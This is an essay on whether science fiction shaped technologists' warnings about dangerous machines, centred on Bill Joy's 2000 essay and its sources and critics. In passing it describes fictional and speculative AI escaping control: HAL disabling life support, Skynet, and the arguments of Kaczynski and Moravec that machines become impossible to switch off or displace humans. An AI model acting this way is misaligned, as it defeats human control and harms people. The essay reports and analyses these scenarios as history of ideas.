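# Science fiction's influence on technologists' beliefs about dangerous machines

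## What the claim says and what would count as evidence for it

Science fiction consists of stories, in any medium, that depend on an invented but supposedly possible science or technology. It has often featured machines that escape human control for about a century. Since the middle of the twentieth century, some technologists (people who research, build or fund technology, here mostly computer scientists, engineers and heads of AI companies) have warned that real machines could do serious harm by acting, copying themselves or improving beyond their makers' control. Many of them grew up on science fiction, and a familiar claim is that the stories shaped their warnings.

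One use of this claim is to explain why technologists think as they do. In TechRadar's *If we don't like it, we'll kill it*, Dave Bradley and Kelly Vero argue that stories have shaped both how people talk about AI and some of the technology. Their book, *Myth-Made Machines*, follows the idea of artificial minds from Greek myth to ChatGPT. An essayist in Scientific American similarly traced tech billionaires' enthusiasm for space colonies and immortality to the science fiction of the 1970s.

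Others want to discredit the warnings. According to Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026), Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, told an interviewer in July of that year that the idea of AI ending humanity was "complete nonsense". He said of such imagined futures, "it's science fiction". In *Orga is not Mecha*, Heffernan explains the AI industry's talk of superintelligent machines by tracing it to fiction, and she also calls the fear irrational because fiction is not science.

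That last step requires more than evidence of where a belief came from. Judging a claim true or false merely by its origin is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy. A chemist may get a formula from a dream, but laboratory tests determine whether it is right. Tracing a belief's origin is also harder than it sounds.

### The stories that keep coming up

Technologists and their critics often mention the same few works. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot" and depicts manufactured workers who rise up and kill almost everyone. Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950) collects stories about robots bound by Three Laws: a robot must not harm a human or let one come to harm, must obey human orders unless that breaks the First Law, and must protect itself unless that breaks either of the others. In the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the computer HAL, which runs a spacecraft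 bound for Jupiter, stops cooperating with the astronauts and turns off life support. In *Star Trek*, a television franchise that began in 1966, intelligent machines are mostly tools for starship crews and sometimes their colleagues. In *The Terminator* (1984), Skynet, a military computer network at war with humanity, sends a killing machine in human form back in time. In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels (1987–2012), vastly intelligent machines run a galactic society, on the whole kindly, for the benefit of its human citizens.

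Some science fiction portrays machines favorably. Someone who grew up on *Star Trek* and Iain M. Banks's novels might well expect machines to be good company, so knowing that a person grew up on science fiction is very little help in predicting whether they fear machines, unless we also know which stories they read.

### Five things "influence" can mean

To say that a story influenced a technologist is to say that without it, the person would have believed something different, or believed the same thing later or less firmly. This causal claim is unclear unless we specify what the story changed, because "influence" can refer to at least five different things.

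A person may get a new idea from a story, which is the kind of influence most people picture but may be the least common of the five. Dillon (2022), in *Tell me what you read (or watch)*, argues that claims of such direct influence are very rare and often turn out to be apocryphal. The standard example is the communications satellite, which the novelist Arthur C. Clarke proposed in a 1945 letter to the magazine *Wireless World*, not in a story, while he was a young air force officer. Dillon also gives a better example. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky took the space elevator from Clarke's fiction and spent six months with scientists at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory trying, without success, to design a pulley that would haul things into space.

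A story may also make an idea the person already had seem possible. An engineer can know the phrase "self-improving machine" for years and not take it seriously until a good novel shows step by step how one might develop. *Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026) separates imagination, what people can envision, from expectations, what they think is likely. The study interviewed young adults, not technologists, but the distinction is just as useful here. A film can give a viewer a vivid picture of a robot uprising without changing how likely the viewer thinks one is.

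Science fiction can also influence people's choice of career. One AI researcher told Dillon's team that Asimov's robot stories were a key reason they went into cognitive robotics, in the hope of becoming a real Susan Calvin, the robot expert in those stories. Bradley describes Pete Bonasso, an engineer who has credited HAL as an inspiration for his work on AI systems for NASA. Bonasso wanted to build something like HAL, even though HAL turns on its crew. Drawing a person into a field is a real effect, but it is not the same as giving the person a belief about danger. If a reader of Asimov becomes a roboticist and starts to worry about robots after twenty years of working with them, the book caused the worry only by leading the reader into that work.

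Fiction may only supply words and images for a belief that a person holds on other grounds. Bradley recalls that one of the first jokes he saw about ChatGPT was that Skynet had come online. A researcher who fears loss of control because of a technical argument may also say "Skynet", because everybody knows the film. Strictly speaking, the film has not influenced that belief, since the researcher would hold it anyway. Other cases fall in between. A specialist in network technology told Dillon's team that William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* had not given his group its research ideas, but had made them think about a cooler interface.

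The remaining possibility is that fiction has the opposite effect, and a person discounts a danger *because* they first met it in a story. Someone who has seen *The Terminator* may hear every later warning about machines as the plot of that film. Huang might be an example. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Nvidia CEO, Jensen Huang* reports that, on the podcast No Priors, he granted that many people had grown up enjoying science fiction but complained that it did not help the discussion of AI risk. His scepticism may have other sources, though. He told Axios that some companies hope for regulation to their own advantage, and his own company sells the chips that AI runs on. Showing that fiction made him sceptical would take the same kind of evidence as showing that it made somebody else afraid.

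### Self-report

Most of the evidence comes from technologists' own accounts, usually given many years later. Some are published recollections, such as those in the computer scientist Bill Joy's 2000 essay about the dangers of new technology. Others come from interviews, such as those Dillon and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard held with twenty AI researchers for *What AI researchers read*. These accounts are useful because they are first-hand, but they can easily be wrong. People reshape their memories to fit what they became, and a company founder has some reason to prefer a version in which a childhood book inspired their later work.

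The best numbers on self-report come from astronomers, and they illustrate the problem. *Evidencing the interaction between science fiction enthusiasm and career aspirations* (Stanway, 2022) describes a poster at the British national astronomy meeting of July 2022, where attendees could place a sticker to show how much they loved or loathed science fiction and how far it had influenced their career or life choices. Of the 239 who did, 93% liked it and 69% said it had influenced them. *On the links between Astronomy, Astronomers and Science Fiction* (Boissier, 2024) reports 110 French astronomers' answers to similar questions in an online form. Of these, 88% liked the genre, but only 46% reported any influence.

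Boissier guesses that the gap exists because science fiction has a low standing in France, which makes French astronomers slower to admit that it influenced them. If he is right, much of what such surveys measure is how respectable it is to say yes. He adds that his small sample and different method could each account for some of the difference.

Both surveys asked about careers and lives, and neither asked about beliefs. Bradley cites the British figures as good evidence that science fiction influences the people who go on to build the future, but that claim goes well beyond what the figures show. Science fiction can influence people's beliefs without influencing their careers. Stanway describes an earlier survey of 575 people interested in *Doctor Who*, the long-running British television series. Most respondents felt that the fiction had influenced their worldview, but at least three quarters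 of those who answered the question about education or career saw no effect on either.

### Order of events

A story cannot have caused a belief that a person held before encountering it. Checking dates is easy, and it is mostly useful for ruling out causes. Stone (2025), for instance, writes in *National Geographic* that HAL planted in the public's imagination the idea that machines would one day escape our control. Čapek's robots had wiped out humanity on stage more than forty years earlier, so the film may have spread the idea but was hardly its source.

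Fiction appearing before a belief is only weak evidence that it influenced the belief. For example, the original *Star Trek*, which ran from 1966 to 1969, is often said to have helped double the number of women starting science and engineering degrees between 1970 and 1974. Stanway mentions this claim to show how much of the literature rests on anecdote. The dates fit, but the women's movement could also explain the increase. For an individual technologist, the relevant date is when he or she read the book, and usually the only evidence for that is self-report.

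### Traces in a text

A warning about dangerous machines may contain a phrase, a scene or a line of reasoning from a novel. Historians of ideas have argued for decades about whether such a resemblance is good evidence of influence. Asard, in *Quentin Skinner and His Critics*, recounts how Skinner, a historian of political thought, accused his colleagues of seeing influence wherever two texts happened to resemble each other. Skinner's own standard required that the later writer knew the earlier work, could not have found the idea anywhere else, and could not have thought of it alone. Hyrkkänen, in *On Tracing Influences in Intellectual History*, goes further and calls intellectual influence practically impossible to prove. He adds that even with proof, one would still have to explain why the thinker took up this influence and not some other.

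The idea that machines are dangerous does badly on Skinner's test. Bradley and Vero trace the artificial servant back to the golden workers of the Greek god Hephaestus and to the Golem of Jewish legend. This is good evidence that the theme is old, but it weakens the case for any single film's influence, because a technologist could have found the idea in many other places. Technologists could also think of some ideas without help, such as that a machine with a task might resist being switched off.

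Even an open reference to science fiction may be weak evidence of influence. The paper that introduced a cosmological model called "Cardassian expansion" notes that the Cardassians are a people in *Star Trek* bent on taking over the universe, but nobody supposes that the physics came from the show. A piece of software for studying planets around other stars is also called TERMINATOR. Stronger evidence would be a technologist repeating a detail found in only one story, preferably a mistake, with no other reason to repeat it. That test would still miss some people who were influenced, because readers can take away something quite unlike what the author wrote. In *Silicon Valley reads a lot of science fiction*, Kane presents the historian Jill Lepore's view that tech leaders miss things in their favourite stories.

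### Readers and non-readers

The Blaze's *Sci-Fi's Secret Future* quotes a promotional email in which the Future Vision XPRIZE, a competition, said that the world's greatest innovators "were all sci-fi nerds first" and listed Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos, Martin Cooper and others. The list omits science fiction fans who invented nothing and inventors who never read science fiction.

Suppose that out of 100 technologists, 90 grew up on science fiction and 10 did not, and that 45 of the readers and 5 of the non-readers worry about dangerous machines. A journalist who interviews only the 50 worriers will find that 90% of them are science fiction readers. But half of the readers and half of the non-readers worry, so reading made no visible difference in this group. The journalist would need all four numbers to see this. In practice, non-readers are hard to find, at least if other technical fields resemble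 British astronomy, where only 16 of Stanway's 239 respondents disliked the genre.

Suppose, though, that somebody did find enough non-readers, and that the readers did worry more. Two other explanations would remain.

The first is a common cause. A girl of ten who likes taking radios apart might borrow Asimov from the library because it has robots in it, then study engineering eight years later for much the same reason. She would probably have become an engineer without the books. Her habit of wondering where machines are heading could likewise produce both a taste for robot stories and, later, a worry about robots. Some of the astronomers in a smaller survey that Stanway ran at her own university described something close to this. They were interested in science first, and science fiction added to a sense of wonder that one of them had got from books about the planets at the age of five.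 Stanway thinks it likely that astronomy and science fiction appeal to the same people.

The second is reverse influence, in which ideas travel from scientists to storytellers. Heffernan notes that Stanley Kubrick consulted computer scientists while making *2001*. An engineer who left the cinema in 1968 worried about computers like HAL may have been reacting partly to his own profession's expectations. The film would then have passed on an idea that did not start in fiction, and that the engineer could have got from a colleague. This kind of influence is not unusual. Boissier points out that the astronomer Fred Hoyle wrote science fiction, and that a Columbia University astronomer supplied some of the jokes in the cartoon series *Futurama*.

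### Experiments

An experiment can deal with both problems. A researcher recruits a few hundred people, randomly assigns half to watch *The Terminator* and the rest to watch a film of the same length about something else, and then asks everyone how likely they think a machine catastrophe is. Random assignment should put about equal numbers of people who took radios apart as children in each group, and it prevents anyone from choosing the film because of what they already believed. If the two groups' answers then differ by more than luck would explain, the film caused the difference.

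The film's effect, however, may be small and short-lived. One evening in a laboratory is very different from years of reading in adolescence, the volunteers are seldom technologists, and most of the comparison group will already have seen *The Terminator*. An experiment can show that stories are able to change beliefs, but not that a story changed a particular engineer's beliefs forty years ago. The best evidence for that would probably be diaries or letters from the time in which the engineer believes one thing before reading a book and another afterward, and gives a reason that came from the book. The evidence would be considerably stronger if colleagues with the same training who never read the book kept their earlier beliefs.

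## Bill Joy's essay of 2000 and the part fiction played in it

In April 2000 the technology magazine *Wired* published a long warning by Bill Joy about robots, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (the building of machines and materials molecule by molecule). Joy was a computer industry insider who had written much of Berkeley Unix, a widely used operating system, and was co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems. Karin (2000), who directed an American supercomputing partnership, adds that Joy had co-chaired the President's Information Technology Advisory Committee and was repeating his worries on CNN and at the Aspen Institute.

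Joy's *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) is a good test of the claim that science fiction makes technologists afraid of machines, because Joy names the stories he grew up on and recounts step by step how he became alarmed.

### What Joy argued

Joy's main worry is self-replication. A bomb blows up once, but a machine or organism that copies itself can become many. If a tiny machine could copy itself in an hour, and every copy did the same, there would be about 17 million after one day and about 280 trillion after two, provided they never ran out of material or energy. Joy had worked on computer networks for 25 years and had seen how messages can multiply out of control. The worst result there was a disabled network, but engineered germs, robots and nanomachines would multiply in the physical world.

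The nanotechnological version of this accident is called grey goo. Eric Drexler, whose book *Engines of Creation* (1986) made nanotechnology famous, imagined "assemblers", molecular machines that could build almost anything, including more assemblers. He warned that tough artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen, out-compete real bacteria and reduce the living world to dust in days. As Joy explains, the goo need not be grey or gooey; specialists chose the name to convey that something that could wipe out life might still be less interesting than crabgrass.

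Joy thought a small group or even a single person could cause such a disaster. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, so for a long time only states could build them. He expected the new technologies to require little besides knowledge, which would make possible what he called "knowledge-enabled mass destruction." He also expected companies to develop these technologies for profit, with no reason to advertise the dangers.

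Joy based his timetable on how fast he expected computer chips to improve. Until 1999 he believed that chips would stop improving at their usual rate around 2010. New work in molecular electronics, which uses single molecules as parts of circuits, persuaded him that progress could continue for another thirty years. Computers would then be a million times as powerful by 2030 as the personal computers of 2000, doubling in power about every eighteen months. Joy thought this might be enough to build a robot as intelligent as a person, and that such a robot would be "only a small step" from a robot species.

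Joy's remedy is what he calls relinquishment, which means not developing the technologies that are too dangerous and limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He ruled out two alternatives first. Humanity could scatter into space, but most people would stay behind, and the problems might follow those who left. It could also build shields, such as the artificial immune system for the whole biosphere that Drexler had proposed, but that might attack the biosphere itself. Joy's precedent for relinquishment is the United States' decision to give up biological weapons, which the treaties of 1972 and 1993 on biological and chemical weapons extended to other countries. He wanted similar inspections for the new technologies, and an oath for scientists like the one doctors take.

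Very little of Joy's argument depends on fiction. His longest comparison is with the making of the atomic bomb. He doubts that engineers would keep control of intelligent machines because he had spent twenty years of his own career trying and failing to make computers as reliable as he wanted.

### How he says he changed his mind

Joy dates his unease to a conversation in a hotel bar at a technology conference in the autumn of 1998. He was sitting with John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, when Ray Kurzweil, the inventor of the first reading machine for the blind, came over. Kurzweil and Searle had just been on a panel together, and they continued their argument. Kurzweil said that people were going to become robots or fuse with them, and Searle said that this couldn't happen because robots couldn't be conscious. Joy had heard such talk before and had always placed sentient robots "in the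 realm of science fiction", but now an inventor whose record he respected was giving him a strong argument that they were close.

Kurzweil gave Joy part of a forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Joy thought it understated the dangers, and he was most troubled by a passage quoted in it. According to the passage, people will let machines make more and more decisions because machines decide better. Eventually society will be too complicated for people to run, and switching the machines off would amount to suicide. If people do keep control, it will belong to a tiny elite that no longer needs anyone else. The reader learns only on the next page that the passage is by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist. Joy considered Kaczynski criminally insane but saw some merit in his reasoning.

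Around the same time, Joy found *Robot*, by Hans Moravec, a leading roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. Moravec writes that after a land bridge joined the Americas, northern mammals with slightly better metabolisms and nervous systems wiped out almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. He argues that robots would do the same to people in a completely free market. Robotic industries would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until humans could not afford to live. Taxes on those industries might support humans in comfort, perhaps for a long time.

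Joy flew to Los Angeles to discuss these passages with Danny Hillis, a supercomputer designer whose knowledge he respected more than anyone's. Hillis said that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them.

Frightening fiction enters the story only at this point. While thinking about Kurzweil, Kaczynski and Moravec, Joy "suddenly remembered" *The White Plague*, a Frank Herbert novel he had read almost twenty years before. In the novel, a molecular biologist goes insane after his family is murdered and takes revenge by releasing a plague. Joy also thought of the Borg, the part-robotic, part-biological hive creatures of *Star Trek*.

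The final push came in the summer of 1999, when the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told Joy that molecular electronics had become practical. Joy then reread *Engines of Creation*, which he remembered had left him feeling good about nanotechnology when he read it in the 1980s. He was dismayed to find that he had forgotten most of its long section on dangers.

At a nanotechnology conference in October 1989, Joy told the audience that scientists could not simply do their science and ignore the ethical issues. So he was already worried to some extent nine years before the conversation in the hotel bar. Physicists then convinced him that nanotechnology might not work, or at least not soon, and he moved on to other projects. Over those ten years, his worry about nanotechnology fell and rose again with what physicists told him was feasible, though he knew *The White Plague* the whole time.

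### The fiction in the essay

Joy uses more fiction than his critics usually mention, and he uses it for quite different purposes.

| Work | When he met it | What he uses it for |
|---|---|---|
| Robert Heinlein, *Have Spacesuit Will Travel* | By high school | To recall his delight in space travel, which made him want a telescope |
| Isaac Asimov, *I, Robot* | By high school | To recall his early reading; a note also quotes the Three Laws beside Moravec's idea of laws that make robot industries be "nice" |
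| The original *Star Trek* | In his youth, on Thursday nights | To describe a hopeful human future that he adopted as his own |
| Frank Herbert, *The White Plague* | Almost twenty years before the essay | To imagine a lone avenger with a biologist's skills, and to name his main fear about genetic engineering |
| The Borg, from later *Star Trek* | He does not say | To ask why robot disasters had not worried him before, and to illustrate machines that escape ethical limits |
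| Kurt Vonnegut, *Cat's Cradle* | He does not say | To give a footnote on grey goo a comparison: ice-nine, a form of ice that freezes the oceans |
| Irving Stone, *The Agony and the Ecstasy* | He does not say | To compare programming with Michelangelo freeing statues from stone |
| Woody Allen's film *Manhattan* | He does not say | To ask what makes life worth living |

The last two are not science fiction. Joy also had a joke from the years when he enjoyed explaining nanotechnology to people who had never heard of it. He would give them the homework of using it to create a vampire and, for extra credit, an antidote.

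Joy encountered the cheerful works in his youth and the dark ones as an adult. *Star Trek* appealed to him because "ethical humans, not robots, dominated this future" and its crews followed strong moral rules, such as not interfering with less advanced civilisations. *The White Plague* came out in 1982, the year he helped found Sun, and the Borg first appeared on television in 1989, twenty years after the original series ended.

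Joy wrote the passage about his childhood to explain why his fear came so late, not where it came from. He opens it by saying that nothing about how he got involved with computers suggested that he would face questions like these. He then recalls Heinlein, Asimov, *Star Trek*, mathematics and all-night programming, and remarks that he saw no robots "here, or anywhere near".

### Did the stories make him afraid?

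Joy knew science fiction for about thirty years without worrying about robots, and any claim that he feared machines because he grew up on the genre has to explain that gap. He asks in the essay why disasters like the Borg, a staple of science fiction, had not concerned him earlier. Part of his answer is that people get used to new things too quickly and had not yet grasped that these technologies could copy themselves. His remark about the hotel bar suggests that he also regarded thinking robots as science fiction, and so did not have to consider them as engineering. The mathematician I. J. Good had advised in 1965 that science fiction is sometimes worth taking seriously, but Joy had not done so on this subject. If fiction affected his belief that robots were dangerous at all, it may well have delayed it.

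*The White Plague* is a better example of fiction's influence on Joy. He comments that we are lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician and not a molecular biologist, which links the real bomber to Herbert's fictional avenger. He later says that his "own major concern" about genetic engineering is that someone could use it to create a White Plague. The lone destroyer with expert knowledge is central to his argument. The novel was probably not necessary, since Joy could have got that figure from Kaczynski alone and bioterrorism was already a known subject in 2000. But it seems to have helped him see what someone with Kaczynski's kind of hatred could do with training in molecular biology.

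Joy's essay cannot rule out a stronger early influence from fiction, because he was reconstructing the origin of his fear from memory, which is selective. He forgot a lengthy warning in Drexler's book, even though the book made a "big impression" on him, so he could also have forgotten a frightening story he read at fourteen. That possibility is not evidence that such an influence existed. Selective memory could also have made fiction seem more influential than it was, because a person who has just become alarmed will find alarming stories easier to recall.

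Early reading might also have prepared Joy without frightening him. He calls Moravec's passage about robots and marsupials "a textbook dystopia", though Moravec thought that robot successors would be a fine thing. Decades of stories may plausibly have taught Joy to recognise the plot, but others with similar preparation drew the opposite conclusion. Schirrmacher's *Beyond 2001* (2000) describes a visit to Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher who was full of hope about the field and called himself "a dyed-in-the-wool Trekkie". If *Star Trek* prepared both men, something else must explain their different conclusions.

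### What Moravec, Kurzweil and Drexler brought with them

Fiction could also have influenced Joy indirectly. He got his alarming ideas from non-fiction, but its writers may have got theirs from novels.

Moravec fits this suggestion best. In Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, he recalls getting three free books from the Science Fiction Book Club when he was about ten. They included Arthur C. Clarke's *Childhood's End* and a volume containing A. E. van Vogt's *The World of Null-A*, in which a giant thinking computer oversees the contests that decide everyone's place in society. Moravec reread the books six or seven times, and the computer seemed to him the most real thing in van Vogt's novel. He says the idea of creating an intelligent machine "really caught my fancy", and that as a child he was very disappointed to realise he wasn't a robot.

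Moravec's is one of the clearest accounts a technologist has given of an idea that came from a book, but other accounts of his childhood make the book's influence less certain. According to Platt, in *Superhumanism*, Moravec was four when his father helped him build a little wooden man that danced when he turned a crank, and it excited him that a few parts could seem to have a life of their own. Carnegie Mellon University's *Hans Moravec biography* says he built his first robot at ten, out of tin cans, batteries, lights and a motor. He was therefore reading about thinking machines at about the age he built a toy one, and he had made the dancing man well before either. He might have become a roboticist without van Vogt, and might have picked van Vogt's computer as his favourite character because he already liked machines.

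Moravec may have drawn on fiction, but it did not make him fear intelligent machines. In November 1998, the same autumn as Joy's evening in the hotel bar, he said in Robot Books' *Interview with Hans Moravec* (1998) that producing artificial offspring who surpass us would be "the grandest success possible" for humanity. He expected the machines to look after people the way dutiful children look after ageing parents. If van Vogt's computer did reach Joy through Moravec, Joy did not share Moravec's optimism about it. In the passage that disturbed Joy, Moravec also argues from marsupials and market prices, which have no obvious source in *The World of Null-A*.

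Ideas also passed from researchers to novelists. When Blair asked whether a space elevator in one of Moravec's books came from Clarke, Moravec answered that he had thought of it first. Clarke's novel *The Fountains of Paradise* cites a paper by Moravec, for which the AI researcher John McCarthy had suggested the idea. Clarke praised Moravec's *Robot*, and the online biography *Hans Moravec* quotes him calling it "the most awesome work of controlled imagination I have ever encountered". In 1998 Moravec had just discovered the novelist Greg Egan, whose fiction, he told Robot Books, works out the same consequences of conscious robots that he had reached himself. These exchanges make it hard to say which ideas started as fiction.

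The connection is much weaker for Kurzweil. According to Kirkus Reviews, he contributed to a 1997 book in which scientists compared HAL, the computer in *2001*, with real machines. He argued that by 2001 people would be able to talk to computers and expect them to obey. His contribution shows that, as an established inventor, he was willing to discuss a film, but it gives little evidence of what formed his views.

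Kurzweil's forecasts rest on rates of growth. In Partisan Review (2002) he describes a Nobel Prize-winning biologist who said that runaway nanotechnology was a hundred years away. Kurzweil replied that this was a good estimate at today's rate of progress, but that the rate doubles every ten years. If it does, a hundred years of progress at today's rate would take about thirty years. He may be wrong about the doubling, but readers can dispute it without knowing what he read as a boy. He also complained that people kept presenting him as the optimist and Joy as the pessimist, when he recognised the dangers too.

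In the passage about grey goo that Joy quotes, Drexler compares artificial replicators with leaves, bacteria, pollen, viruses and fruit flies, and he seems to have been thinking about biology. Joy traces nanotechnology itself to a lecture that the physicist Richard Feynman gave in 1959. Vonnegut's ice-nine appeared in 1963, long before Drexler's book, but Joy was the one who noticed that it resembles grey goo, and the resemblance is poor evidence that Drexler borrowed the idea.

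### What critics did with his reading

Frank Schirrmacher, one of the publishers of the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, brought Joy, Kurzweil and others to the forefront of public discussion in Germany within a few weeks, according to the editor's introduction to his *Wake-Up Call for Europe Tech*. Schirrmacher's essay about Freitas opens with a visitor to Dallas who tells himself that Joy's worries must be "nothing more than science fiction" and is pleased to have found a scientist's rejoinder to them.

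Freitas's reply to Joy's claims offers no reassurance, since he considered Joy's concerns legitimate. His thirty pages of calculations are about how to detect runaway nanomachines and stop them. For instance, he works out how one could use global warming to measure their spread.

Other readers responded to Joy's biography. Schirrmacher reports that intellectuals were most contemptuous of the passage about Asimov, Heinlein and *Star Trek*, and judged the warning by it, as science fiction in the style of an American soap. He thinks their contempt is a mistake, because historians routinely ask what formed the people who changed the world, and the engineers who grew up on *Star Trek* now had the money and training to pursue what they had seen. He compares them to Heinrich Schliemann, the archaeologist whose generation was obsessed with Homer and who set out to find Troy.

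That is a good reason to study what engineers read. Schliemann's example also counts against the idea that a belief from a story must be false, since he dug where some of Homer's readers placed Troy and found an ancient city. But Schirrmacher exaggerates when he writes that Joy claims to have been influenced and motivated "above all" by *Star Trek*. Joy says that the programme made a big impression on him and that its dream became part of his own. He never ranks it first or names it as a source of his fears.

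The press also framed Joy's warning in terms of science fiction. Dixon (2000), in *Our Technological Future*, reported on it for a New Jersey newspaper under the heading "Star Trek or Terminator?", although the main text of Joy's essay does not mention *The Terminator*.

The Canadian science fiction novelist Robert J. Sawyer answered Joy within days, in The Globe and Mail (2000). He begins with a *Star Trek* episode in which Captain Kirk tells his crew that "risk is our business" and persuades them to accept a risky offer of alien technology. Sawyer says viewers remember the speech but forget the ending, in which the people who lend their bodies to the aliens almost die, one alien commits murder, two kill themselves, and nobody gets the technology. He then sums up Joy's essay as the refrain of much 1950s science fiction, that there are things man was not meant to know.

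This is a reasonable summary, since Joy does write that certain knowledge is best forgone. But he anticipated the complaint. He agrees that knowledge is good and that open access to it is a long-held value, but says that a clear danger of extinction would be reason to reconsider. He also goes beyond the warning of a 1950s film by citing biological weapons as a precedent.

Sawyer agrees with Joy about artificial intelligence. He sees no reason why machines more intelligent than people would want to be their slaves, and he wants to put the brakes on their development. But he rejects giving up genetic research that could cure a child with leukaemia, or nanotechnology that could supply everyone with food and shelter. He adds that nobody could keep nanotechnology from the masses, because someone would only need to smuggle one microscopic machine out of a laboratory. He means this as a promise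 of plenty, but the same difficulty of containing the technology frightened Joy. In a comment under his *Bill Joy, 15 years on* (2015), Sawyer still thought that conscious AI could threaten humanity's existence, though he had by then written three novels about how it might turn out well.

The most substantial objection, which has little to do with Joy's reading, is that he predicts the course of each technology as if nothing around it would react. Brown and Duguid (2001) call this tunnel vision in *Don't Count Society Out*. They cite a physicist who promised in 1940 that uranium would soon power family cars and homes, without accounting for engineering problems, protest or regulation. Genetically modified food had seemed unstoppable in the late 1990s, until consumers, farmers and regulators in several countries turned against it.

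They make a similar point about replication. A seaweed was spreading along the coasts of France and California only because it had found a suitable place without predators. Artificial replicators would depend even more on their surroundings, which people can change. If a machine copied itself every hour, somebody or something would interrupt the doubling long before it reached the trillions. This is a strong reply to the idea that one accident would lead almost automatically to grey goo. It is weaker against a person who designs a replicator to survive outdoors, whom Joy also feared.

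Brown and Duguid say that real robots are nothing like the Daleks, the exterminating machines of the science fiction series *Doctor Who*, because they lack conversation, common sense and any social life. They report that experts at a conference in 2000 rated the possibility of robots eventually displacing human beings at zero on a scale from zero to five. Their argument is partly out of date, since they wrote that computer science was almost as far as ever from the linguistic competence of a five-year-old, and chatbots now converse fluently.

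Joy had some answers to the charge that he left society out. In the essay he calls for treaties, inspections and a code of conduct, and mentions his proposal that the American Academy of Arts and Sciences take up these dangers alongside its work on arms control. Brown and Duguid quote his line that we have "no plan, no control, no brakes", but immediately afterwards he asks whether it is too late to change course and says he doesn't believe so. In a later article for *The Washington Post*, quoted in The New York Review of Books, he listed five first steps, among them an international body to examine new technologies in public and stricter liability that would make companies insure against the harm they cause. These are the kind of social institutions his critics wanted. He says much less about how society would respond if nobody planned anything, so the objection still holds on that point.

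Joy also reports that some people who already knew about the dangers dismissed them as old hat, since experts had written about them before. He replies that knowing about a danger is no reason not to act on it. The same reply applies to anyone who dismisses a warning because the plot is familiar from films.

### From the warning to a novel, and Dyson's review

Joy's essay soon became material for fiction. In Michael Crichton's thriller *Prey* (2002), a struggling company loses control of a swarm of tiny robots that reproduce, learn and hunt. Reason's *Be Afraid* (2002) says that the book "effectively fictionalizes" Joy's article, and that Crichton added an introductory essay to make clear that he meant the warning seriously. The New Atlantis points out that experts had worried about grey goo since the 1980s, and that Joy had raised the alarm before Crichton did. Readers who first met the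 idea in *Prey* might wrongly assume that engineers had got it from the thriller.

The physicist Freeman Dyson, whom Joy had quoted twice about the atomic bomb, reviewed Crichton's novel in The New York Review of Books in February 2003. His title, "The Future Needs Us!", reverses Joy's. The Kurzweil Library's *The Future Needs Us!* (2003) describes the review as a libertarian response to both Crichton and Joy.

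Most of the review is about a debate between Dyson and Joy at Davos in January 2001. Joy took an extreme precautionary position, and Dyson, on request, took an extreme libertarian one to make the debate interesting. Dyson agreed that the dangers were real but objected that Joy ignored how well biologists had governed themselves. When gene-splicing began in the 1970s, they stopped their experiments worldwide for ten months and agreed on rules. In the twenty-five years since, he argued, the experiments had caused no serious health hazard. He also saw relinquishing knowledge as censorship and compared it to the book licensing that John Milton opposed in 1644.

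Joy's essay leaves out the gene-splicing moratorium, but it does cover restraint in biology, since its main example of success is the American renunciation of biological weapons. Dyson also discusses the renunciation, but points out that the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty and then violated it on a large scale. This is a serious problem for a plan that relies on inspections, though Dyson still thought the world was better off with the treaty.

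Dyson faults the novel's physics but defends its story. A robot small enough to swim through the capillaries of the lungs could not chase a running man, because air drags more heavily on smaller bodies. Top speed is roughly proportional to length, so the robot would manage a tenth of an inch per second at most, "barely fast enough to chase a snail". Its surface would also be too small to collect enough sunlight to power it. Dyson says these errors do not matter, because the story is about a capable woman who gambles with a risky technology to save her company, and she is believable.

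Dyson compares *Prey* with Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach* (1957), in which radioactive fallout from a nuclear war slowly kills everyone on Earth. Almost all of Shute's details were wrong too. Fallout would not spread evenly, and a few feet of dirt would have protected people from it. But Dyson thinks the book truthfully told the world that nuclear war means death, and that the world listened. He thinks *Prey* has an equally important message, that biological knowledge used irresponsibly also means death. He says he will assume this message is true, without claiming that the novel proves it, and goes on to discuss what should be done about it.

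## How story ideas entered scientists' warnings, from Szilard to Vinge

H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, in his novel *The World Set Free*, more than thirty years before anyone built one. Nevil Shute, by contrast, published *On the Beach* twelve years after Hiroshima, when everybody knew that an atomic bomb could destroy a city. Leo Szilard, the Hungarian physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction, read Wells's novel and later described fairly precisely how it had influenced him. Several scientists who wrote about intelligent machines also mentioned stories, but it is usually harder to tell whether they learned anything from them.

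### Szilard and *The World Set Free*

In Wells's novel, scientists discover artificial radioactivity in 1933 and learn to get industrial power from atoms. A world war breaks out in 1956, atomic bombs destroy the major cities, and the survivors set up a world government. Wells took much of the science from *The Interpretation of Radium*, a popular book by the chemist Frederick Soddy, and dedicated the novel to it. According to the Nuclear Museum, his bombs produce a continual radioactive explosion, unlike real ones, and a character looking down at one sees something like the crater of a small volcano.

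Szilard read the novel in Berlin in 1932. Around 1960, he recalled that it had made a very great impression on him but that he had regarded it as fiction. It did not start him thinking about whether such things could happen, and he had not yet worked in nuclear physics.

In September 1933 Szilard, by then a refugee in London, read in the newspapers that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, had dismissed talk of industrial power from atoms as "moonshine". Szilard was walking the streets thinking about this when, crossing at a traffic light, he saw how Rutherford could be wrong. If a neutron (an uncharged particle from the nucleus) split an atom of some element, and the atom released two neutrons as it split, those two could split two more atoms, releasing four neutrons, and so on. In a large enough lump of the element, the reaction would keep itself going. Historians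 dispute the exact date, but not that Szilard had the idea years before anyone discovered nuclear fission.

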